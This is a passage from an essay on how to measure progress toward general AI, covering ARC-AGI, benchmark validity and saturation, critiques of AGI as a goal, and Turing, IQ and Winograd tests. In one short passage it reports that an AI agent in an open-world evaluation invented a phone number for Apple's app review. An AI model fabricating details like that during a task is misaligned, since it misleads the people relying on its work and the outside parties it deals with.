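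Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts this and argues that the tasks should matter to people, since he sees no meaningful way to rate all possible minds on a single scale.

The definition leaves out things that people value. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, cares mainly about how good the diagnoses are, and much less about how many scans the system needed in training. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would guide research toward flexible systems, and did not claim that his was the only correct one.

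The formula also leaves out computation, time, energy and the risks a system takes while learning, though Chollet says other versions of the definition could include them. He thought that efficient use of information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on in 2019, and that it often goes along with saving energy and avoiding risk. He did not say the same of computation, and a system can use information efficiently while using a great deal of computation. For example, a system that tries billions of possible rules on three examples has used no more experience than a person who sees the right rule at once. Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis concerns limited computation, so Chollet's definition does not cover the condition their argument depends on.

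### Wang's older definition

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has included limited resources in his definition of intelligence since 1995. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, the system must have finite processing power, accept tasks of any content, and handle new tasks that can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time.

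A new bookkeeper is in this position when the employer wants the accounts by noon and half the receipts are missing. The bookkeeper has no procedure that guarantees the right answer and no time to consider every possibility. A calculator adding a column of figures has both the procedure and the time it needs, so by Wang's definition it needs no intelligence.

Chollet and Wang agree that a fixed skill is not intelligence, but Wang's definition is much harder to turn into a test. Wang defines adaptation as adjusting sensibly in light of past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. An examiner who sees only the results could not tell a system that adapts sensibly but gets worse results from one that adapts badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role.

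Wang's account helps explain why specialised programs do so well on tests. Wang writes that in an environment that hardly changes, a system with fixed abilities is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. This is close to Goertzel and Wigmore's premise, but Wang limits it to stable environments. A published test with fixed tasks is such an environment, so specialised programs should outperform intelligent systems on it. Intelligent systems have the advantage when conditions change, unless they change so fast that past experience is useless.

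### Video games that the developers have never seen

Participants in the 2009 Knoxville workshop sketched a test of this kind two years before Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. In the general video-game learning scenario that Adams and colleagues published in 2012, a system has to learn a wide range of games, including new ones unknown to its developers. It gets the same picture and sound as a human player and uses the same controller. It cannot inspect the game's program, so it has to discover the rules by experimenting. The system receives the game's ordinary score as a signal of pleasure or pain.

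Examiners would record how well the system plays and how long it takes to learn. The games could range from Pong, or something even simpler, to three-dimensional shooters such as Half-Life, so that even weak systems could attempt some of them. But many of these games require sharp vision and quick reactions, so a low score might show only that a system sees poorly. Commercial games also stop being unfamiliar to models trained on internet text once guides to them are online.

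### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoids both problems by using small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids that follow the same unstated rule. The test-taker then has to draw the exact output for a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line and make it bounce off a red obstacle. Every puzzle has its own rule. Solving the puzzles is supposed to require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, the sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people have from birth or early childhood.

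The original 1,000 puzzles included a test set of 200 that was hidden from developers of the tested systems. In the human trials, only three people, all with high IQs, tried the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. In one, the test-taker must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes around it, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who received a fee plus $5 for each correct solution. Each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two people. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with performance, which supports the claim that the puzzles do not reward specialised knowledge.

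ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, players have to find out what the guards do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There is no clock, so quick reactions don't help.

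| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Grid puzzle with one main rule | Grid puzzle with several rules | Game without instructions |
| Hidden tasks | 200 | 240 | 110 |
| Human trials | At least one of three people solved each puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two of about ten people completed each game |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Number of moves compared with people |

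The third version comes closest to measuring what Chollet defined. Its score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people. For each level, the makers take the median number of moves among people who completed it on their first attempt, divide it by the number the system used, and square the result. If the median is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. Later levels count for more, and using fewer moves than the median earns a small bonus that can make up for a lower score on another level.

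*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the makers' paper on this version, presents action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk. But reasoning between moves does not count as a move, so a system can do any amount of computation before each one. The score therefore measures how much experience a system uses, and the makers report the cost of each run separately.

The scoring is also harsh on weak systems. To save money, the examiners stop a system once it has used five times the median number of moves on a level. In the example above, a system that improved from 90 moves to 60 would still score zero. The makers consider the effect on total scores negligible, and they are probably right for ranking the best models. But for a team with a half-built system, the cutoff hides the kind of progress that an intermediate test should show.

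### What "100 percent" means for people

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, wrote in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that "Humans score 100%", but its human trials support a weaker claim. Its figures for the 25 public games, in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, add up to 342 attempts, and players completed the game in 145 of them (42 percent). All ten players who tried the easiest game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed one of the hardest. The completion rate is probably lower still on the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones.

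The median for each level excludes people who gave up on it. A system with a full score has therefore matched the typical successful player on every level, which most individual people would not do. Similarly, in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the average person solved about 60 percent of the puzzles they tried, although a panel could solve all of them, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

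The forum user momom2 called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had chosen their measure to produce a striking result. This is too strong a criticism of the test itself, because leaving out games that hardly anyone can finish is reasonable if the aim is to find tasks that are feasible for people but hard for machines. But it is a fair criticism of the slogan, which a reader would naturally take to describe the average person.

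### How hidden tasks answer the trickiness argument

Goertzel and Wigmore's argument applies only to tasks that the builders of specialised programs know in advance. Builders don't know ARC-AGI's test tasks in advance, and because each puzzle or game has its own logic, a program written for one should be useless for the next. The makers of the third version checked this by testing whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on some of the easy opening levels.

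Using unfamiliar tasks blocks the simplest way to game a test, without requiring anyone to examine how the system works. It does not address Goertzel's separate prediction that most unfinished systems would score very poorly on such a test.

Hiding the tasks also leaves their format public. Developers who know that every task will be a coloured grid can build a program specialised for such grids. It might contain a list of operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole, and try combinations of them until one fits all the examples. Most of the successful entries in the first ARC contest, in 2020, worked roughly like this. Together they solved 49 percent of the hidden puzzles, though no single entry solved more than about 20 percent. Such a program has learned very little and can solve only grid puzzles.

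Reusing hidden tasks weakens them further. Four contests used the same 100 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers gave out about 10,000 scores. A team learns almost nothing about the puzzles from one score, but if it keeps every change that raises its score, it will gradually fit its program to them.

### Practising on similar puzzles

Language models made the test's public format a bigger problem. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the possible puzzles so densely that few hidden test puzzles would be unfamiliar. Chollet had warned in 2019 against test tasks for which developers can generate new data at will.

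The makers believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle given as numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of imitations, since the public puzzles and many discussions of them had been online for years.

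Chollet's formula would count all this practice as priors or experience and lower the result, but the benchmark score leaves it out. ARC-AGI limits the experience a system gets during the test, but it can't measure the priors and experience the system already has. ARC-AGI-3 reduces the problem by making the hidden games differ from the public ones and by keeping software written for the test off its official leaderboard. Its makers still can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they can discount special preparation only "to the extent possible".

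### What people and machines bring to the test

A fair comparison of learning efficiency requires test-takers who start with similar knowledge. Chollet tried to ensure this by listing the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the list incomplete, since some puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which the list doesn't mention. Chollet noted that psychologists have not settled what people know innately.

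Differences in what the test-takers already know matter more than gaps in the list. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Taken literally, this rule excludes every large language model, because they have all learned far more than core knowledge. Much of that knowledge is probably irrelevant, since the puzzles contain no words or facts, and the formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. But the models have also learned from descriptions of thousands of games and puzzles, which are clearly relevant. The adults in the human trials had decades of experience too, in many cases including experience with video games. A score therefore compares how well people and AI systems perform when they first encounter a game, and how much they differ in learning efficiency remains unknown.

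### Why a full score would not prove AGI

The format also limits what a score can show. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* points out that each grid puzzle has a single correct answer, which the test-taker finds by looking for the simplest rule that fits. Many real problems, such as how to reorganise a small firm, have several defensible answers, and nobody will confirm afterwards that the chosen one was right.

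The third version adds exploration and leaves players to discover the goal, but the games still follow fixed rules and have definite endings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* names these limits and calls Astra's near-perfect score meaningful progress toward generalisation. ARC Prize had warned at the test's launch, before any machine passed, that a full score would not prove AGI.

The same analysis found that the leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could complete, as programs that search by brute force did. For the leading models, counting moves may add little to counting completed levels.

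It is also unclear whether ARC-AGI scores predict anything outside the test. Chollet listed this among the test's weaknesses in 2019 and proposed large studies of people, and later of AI systems, to find out. He expected that a program that solved the puzzles at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this highly speculative and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would lead to progress in broad cognitive abilities.

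## The view that progress toward AGI is the wrong thing to measure

Researchers who propose lists of abilities, universal formulas or learning tests assume that progress toward AGI is worth measuring. Others disagree, arguing that no set of tasks can represent general ability, that AGI is a bad goal, or that reaching it would matter less than people expect.

### Why no benchmark covers everything

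*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots, another for things that can tickle you), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that it is just as false to claim that a benchmark covers general ability, and that adding tasks would not make the claim true. They discuss broad claims about vision or language rather than AGI, but a test of all abilities has the same problem on a larger scale.

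One of their cases is GLUE, a set of language tasks. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut them to fewer than ten, partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. Another is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects. About 45 percent of the images in one version came from the United States, and only about 1 percent each from China and India. People still draw broad conclusions from scores on such tests. In 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

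A finite test can still be representative. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions because the pollster draws them at random from a list of everyone who can vote. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that general intelligence should cover, so test designers use tasks that seem interesting or are easy to obtain. A high score is good evidence about those tasks and similar ones, and much weaker evidence about the rest.

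### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. A planning test has low construct validity if systems can pass it by recalling published solutions. Gaming, which worried Goertzel and Wigmore, is one way a test can lose construct validity.

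Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They found that:

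- 78 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53 percent gave any evidence of construct validity.

Together, the first two figures imply that only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of their subject. These counts describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and when two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

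People often read too much into the results of a sound test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training.

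*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks that measure something else. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could not be distinguished in this way. In a smaller comparison, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

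Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

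These results cast some doubt on ability profiles, since two scores with different names may reflect the same thing. But Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for overall ability. If better models tend to be better at everything, models will rank similarly on tests of different abilities, even if those abilities are distinct.

Even a test that measures what it claims to may be a poor measure of anything broader. According to *BenchBrowser* (2026), people choosing AI systems often assume a public benchmark represents their own use, although its questions may cover only part of what they need. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance elsewhere, describes the relationship between benchmark scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped".

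### When the best systems get the same score

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its apparent ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance could produce. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Saturation tended to be higher on older benchmarks and on those with fewer questions. The number of questions matters because a lead of 96 percent to 94 could easily be luck on a test with 100 questions, but almost certainly not on one with 10,000.

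Private test sets did not clearly keep benchmarks from becoming too easy. This is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, but the result makes sense. Hiding the tasks makes it harder to prepare for particular questions, but the test will still become too easy once systems have the ability it measures.

Saturation can be good news, since an intermediate test is meant to be passed and, as Akhtar and colleagues note, a saturated test may reflect real mastery. But it makes progress hard to track over many years. Researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, and ten points on the new scale need not represent the same amount of progress as ten on the old one.

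### AGI as a goal

Better tests would not satisfy Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the target itself is harmful. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word for different goals and believe they agree.
- Bad science: vague concepts produce claims that nobody can refute.
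- Presumed neutrality: technical definitions hide political and ethical choices.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck determines which goals researchers pursue.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: other disciplines and the people affected have little say.

They give Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence as an example of presumed neutrality. Mathematically, the formula's results do depend on how someone chooses to weight the environments. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easy to measure, but a system that could earn $50 billion would not necessarily be halfway to general intelligence.

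Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and giving outsiders a larger role in choosing them. They also consider the alternative of defining AGI better. Their main example is a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind that grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman". They accept that such work avoids some of the traps, but doubt that careful definitions can overcome the hype around the word. Scientific American points out that the proposal also doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a general system must handle.

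Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs a unifying goal, it should be to benefit human beings. That may be a better goal than AGI, but it is at least as hard to measure. Their call for specific goals is much more useful to anyone designing a test.

### AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once whether it worked and whose use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. New abilities affect the economy only after companies build products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers.

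Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. Whether a system meets a definition based on impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depends on the world as well as the system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are very hard to check. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can raise benchmark scores without making their systems more useful.

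The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people would not know when AGI had arrived. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Astra is not AGI and that the real thing will be obvious. They rely heavily on earlier technologies to predict slow effects, and those technologies may be a poor guide. Computers helped engineers design better computers, but advanced AI might do the research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk, since a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself rapidly, or the reverse.

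This argument weakens the case for final tests more than the case for intermediate ones. If ability increases without any special threshold, graded measurements become more important because there is no end point to wait for. But without a fixed end point, progress can't be expressed as a percentage of the distance to AGI.

### What the critics would measure instead

Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest methods such as analysing a system's errors, checking its results for different groups of people, and removing one component at a time to see what each contributes. The last method would suit a team with a partly built AGI.

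Another approach is to give a system a long, messy task in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once when it forgot where some login details were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. An ordinary coding benchmark would not have measured most of this.

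Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also make systems look too weak, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires proof that it is human. In the tests they propose, a person can remove such obstacles. But these tests involve only one or two runs, which can show what a system can do but not how often it would succeed or whether it is better than a rival. They therefore recommend using the tests in addition to benchmarks.

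Other critics would measure effects on people. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) asks whether using a system improves people's abilities, decisions, learning, collaboration and trust over time. It warns against mistaking good work done with AI for lasting skill. A student might write better essays with a chatbot but do no better in an exam without it. On economic effects, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between new methods, products, early adoption and later changes in how people work, so that measurements of one stage are not taken as measurements of another.

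These measures are closer to what most people care about, but they only show progress once people use the system. A half-built AGI that nobody uses has no effect on the economy, however promising its design. The results also depend on much more than the system. If a hospital's diagnoses improve after it buys an AI system, better staff training may be part of the reason.

### Why people still want a summary

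Governments and funders have to make decisions about general systems before researchers agree on what to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability. The report recommends combining several imperfect signals and deciding in advance which results should prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. This approach answers the objection that general progress is too vague to act on, but it relies on the specific measures that the critics want.

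Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, warns of the opposite danger, that without a reasonably clear notion of intelligence, each research group judges progress by its own tasks and the results may not combine into overall progress. But Nguyen doubts that a universal definition is possible and treats intelligence as a collection of features that vary by degree.

A flawed common test can also be much better than none. Raji and colleagues write that few developers of face recognition tested their systems on the same photographs before a US government programme began in 1993, so nobody could compare the systems properly. Private impressions of general AI are no more reliable than those separate tests. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some commentators thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

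The best evidence for a summary score comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks covered professional work or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted each model's score on each of these four from its average on the other eleven. The average explained about 77 percent of the variation, and a more detailed set of scores raised this only to about 81 percent.

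Among current models, the measured abilities mostly rise together, which is a problem for the view that a single number is meaningless. It also bears on Alison Gopnik's argument against general intelligence, that different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Abilities may rise together because newer models are built with more resources, so there could still be trade-offs between systems built with the same resources. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

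A summary that ranks current models well may still be a bad measure of the distance to AGI. If every model lacks the same ability, their scores won't differ because of it, so a statistical analysis of those scores cannot reveal that it is missing. This may be true of long-term memory storage, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. Zhu's benchmarks have also been shown to predict only one another, and whether they predict independent professional work is still unknown.

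### Which objections survive a change of name

If researchers stopped using the term AGI and called their scores "breadth of ability", companies could no longer announce that they had reached AGI, and nobody would have to decide what counts as 100 percent. The false consensus and much of the hype around the word would also lose their main support. Objections based on these problems therefore concern the label, or the idea of a single endpoint.

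The objections to the tests would remain even if researchers stopped trying to measure progress toward AGI. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. The scores could still reflect the answer format, saturate, or fail to predict useful work. These problems affect every intermediate test, including tests of a single ability, though a narrower subject makes it easier to decide which tasks belong. There would also still be a gap between ability and economic impact, but it matters only to people who use a test of ability to predict impact.

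Goertzel and Wigmore's argument depends on keeping AGI as the goal, whatever it is called. They regard it as a measurement failure when a specialized program beats a half-built general system, because the score hides progress toward something more valuable. For someone who only wants the task done well, the specialized program is the better system, and the score correctly reflects that.

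## Does a specialised program always pass a test before a partly general one?

Goertzel and Wigmore's argument requires that, for any task, some much simpler program does better than a half-built AGI. The current lack of such a program doesn't refute this, because someone might write one later. But history can be used to check the related claim that, on every test researchers proposed, a specialised program did well before any partly general system did. Language models are the obvious partly general systems to examine, since they attempt almost any task set in words but have lacked abilities such as long-term memory storage.

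### The Turing test

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can raise any subject, so a program written for one subject should fail.

The first contest to use a version of the Turing test took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, with a prize from Hugh Loebner. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass the full test, so they restricted it. Each program discussed one topic chosen by its author, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes how ten judges spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Joseph Weintraub won with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated a judge's own sentence with the pronouns swapped, a trick from the 1960s chatbot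 ELIZA, and when the result made no sense, it seemed whimsical. Five of the ten judges thought the program was a person. Three judges mistook one of the human participants, a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare, for a computer.

Shieber, a referee at the contest, thought that Weintraub deserved to win but that the contest was a mistake. He imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first one, and his rivals build bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers announce that flight has made little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has been studying birds and anatomy the whole time. Shieber saw the same thing in real US government contests on extracting information from text, where entrants were moving from sophisticated language processing to spotting keywords. He concluded that any behavioural test of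 intelligence is either far too difficult for a prize or easy to win with simple tricks. Shieber reached nearly the same conclusion as Goertzel and Wigmore 17 years before they did, but without their theory of why it happens.

Programs still relied on tricks after the contest dropped its restriction on topics. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, which gave it an excuse for knowing little. But these programs won only by beating other programs. The contest ran until 2019 without awarding its silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges.

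General language models eventually did much better. In the experiment reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models were given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the overall results, in which 50 percent means that judges could not tell the machine from the person.

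| System | Persona | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and no specialised program has come close to the resulting score. Someone who saw only the rows for ELIZA and GPT-4o might well conclude that Goertzel and Wigmore were right, because ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more general system.

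The persona is also a trick, similar to the desert island. Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a judge who chose GPT-4.5 with 87 percent confidence because of its "human vibes". Passing is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped, whether the program is specialised or partly general.

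Five minutes may also be too short. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit, and judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, usually after about 12 minutes. But this was an older model, instructed to write formally and in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen later repeated their own experiment with 15-minute games, and judges still took GPT-5 with a persona for the human 59 percent of the time.

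A Finnish experiment suggests that the time limit matters even less. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona from the instructions that people received. The games were in Finnish and had no time limit. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the true success rate could be as high as about two thirds, but it is very unlikely to be near the 97 percent in Temtsin and colleagues' experiment. The choice of model and instructions probably explains most of the difference. The judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, but when they judged by language, they were wrong more often than right.

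The gap may be closing on other kinds of imitation too. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests covering six tasks, including captioning images and estimating colours.

### IQ tests

Specialised programs have succeeded most clearly on IQ tests. Researchers used these tests because people who do well on them tend to do well at many other things. Some went further and proposed that a machine is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence.

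*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that looked for keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. Given "3, 6, 12, 24", for example, it would check whether each number was a fixed multiple of the one before. It could not handle pictures, directions or odd-one-out questions, so for these it received the average score for random guessing.

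| Test | The program's score |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A Norwegian test | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program's average over the 12 tests was 96, close to the human average of 100. This overstates its ability a little, because eight of the tests came from the same author and suited the program. Weighting the five test sources equally lowers the average to 83. The researchers also had to rewrite most of the questions into a form the program could read. Still, even 83 is a remarkable score for a program that has no knowledge of the world.

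Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that a third-year student wrote the program in a quarter of a semester and that it passed tests it had not seen before. Hiding the questions did not help much, because the types of question were familiar. The program also scored slightly better than people on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's own set of letter sequences. *AI Evaluation (2014)* calls the program a "big switch", although the program itself was very small.

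*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) attributes the problem to an IQ test's assumption that the person taking it is not just a collection of algorithms for answering IQ questions. Nobody needed to check this assumption because it is true of every human.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to develop a new set of tests for computers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the testers would end up choosing whatever questions machines could not yet answer, and would have to replace them every year or so. Websites already did this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors had to type to show they were human. CAPTCHAs separated people from programs but did not measure the intelligence of either.

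General models have since caught up. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of about 136 on a public test from Mensa Norway, but only about 116 on a test that had never been online. Familiar questions therefore seem to help general systems too.

### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that was harder to fake than conversation and simpler to mark. In 2011 he proposed Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and Levesque hoped that statistics about which words occur together wouldn't either, so that a program would have to know something about trophies and suitcases.

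The Winograd Schema Challenge was a fair trial for specialised programs. Entrants knew the format, examples were public, and a program that came close to human performance would win $25,000. At the only contest, in 2016, the best entry got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing.

Language models overtook such programs within three years. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent story, scored about 71 percent on the standard set of 273 questions, on which people score about 92 percent. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90 percent by further training RoBERTa, a general language model, on about 40,000 similar problems. GPT-3 scored 88 percent in 2020 without any training on the task.

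The models' scores may be inflated. Many of the questions were online, and OpenAI found that about 45 percent of them overlapped with GPT-3's training data. But GPT-3 scored less than three percentage points lower on the rest. Some of the questions were also easier than Levesque intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and a program can answer correctly just because people repair roofs more often than trees. Only about one question in seven has this flaw, though.

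By 2022, researchers who had helped to run the contest had declared the challenge defeated, while doubting that the winners had common sense. They may have been right about common sense, but that is a different complaint from Goertzel and Wigmore's. A weak, unfinished general system passed the test before any simple program built for it, which Goertzel and Wigmore's premise rules out.

### Text compression

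In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize as a measure that nobody could game. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the universal intelligence formula, has offered the prize since 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. A program that predicts the next letter well needs less space to store it, and good prediction requires knowledge of language and the world. For example, a program that knows the capital of France needs very few bits to store "Paris" in a sentence about the French capital.

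Goertzel agreed that a humanlike mind attached to a compressor would probably do very well. But he expected entrants to make small gains by adjusting existing compressors, which would not bring them closer to AGI. He thought dramatic progress would be very hard, and that there might be nothing between it and the small gains. The Loebner Prize, in his view, had the same problem.

He was largely right about the contest. Since 2020, entrants have had to compress a text of a billion characters on a single processor core, and the size of the program counts toward the result. By September 2024, the record had fallen by about 5 percent, from 117 million bytes to 111 million. The winning programs belong to a family of compressors with many adjustments for this one text, such as putting similar articles next to each other.

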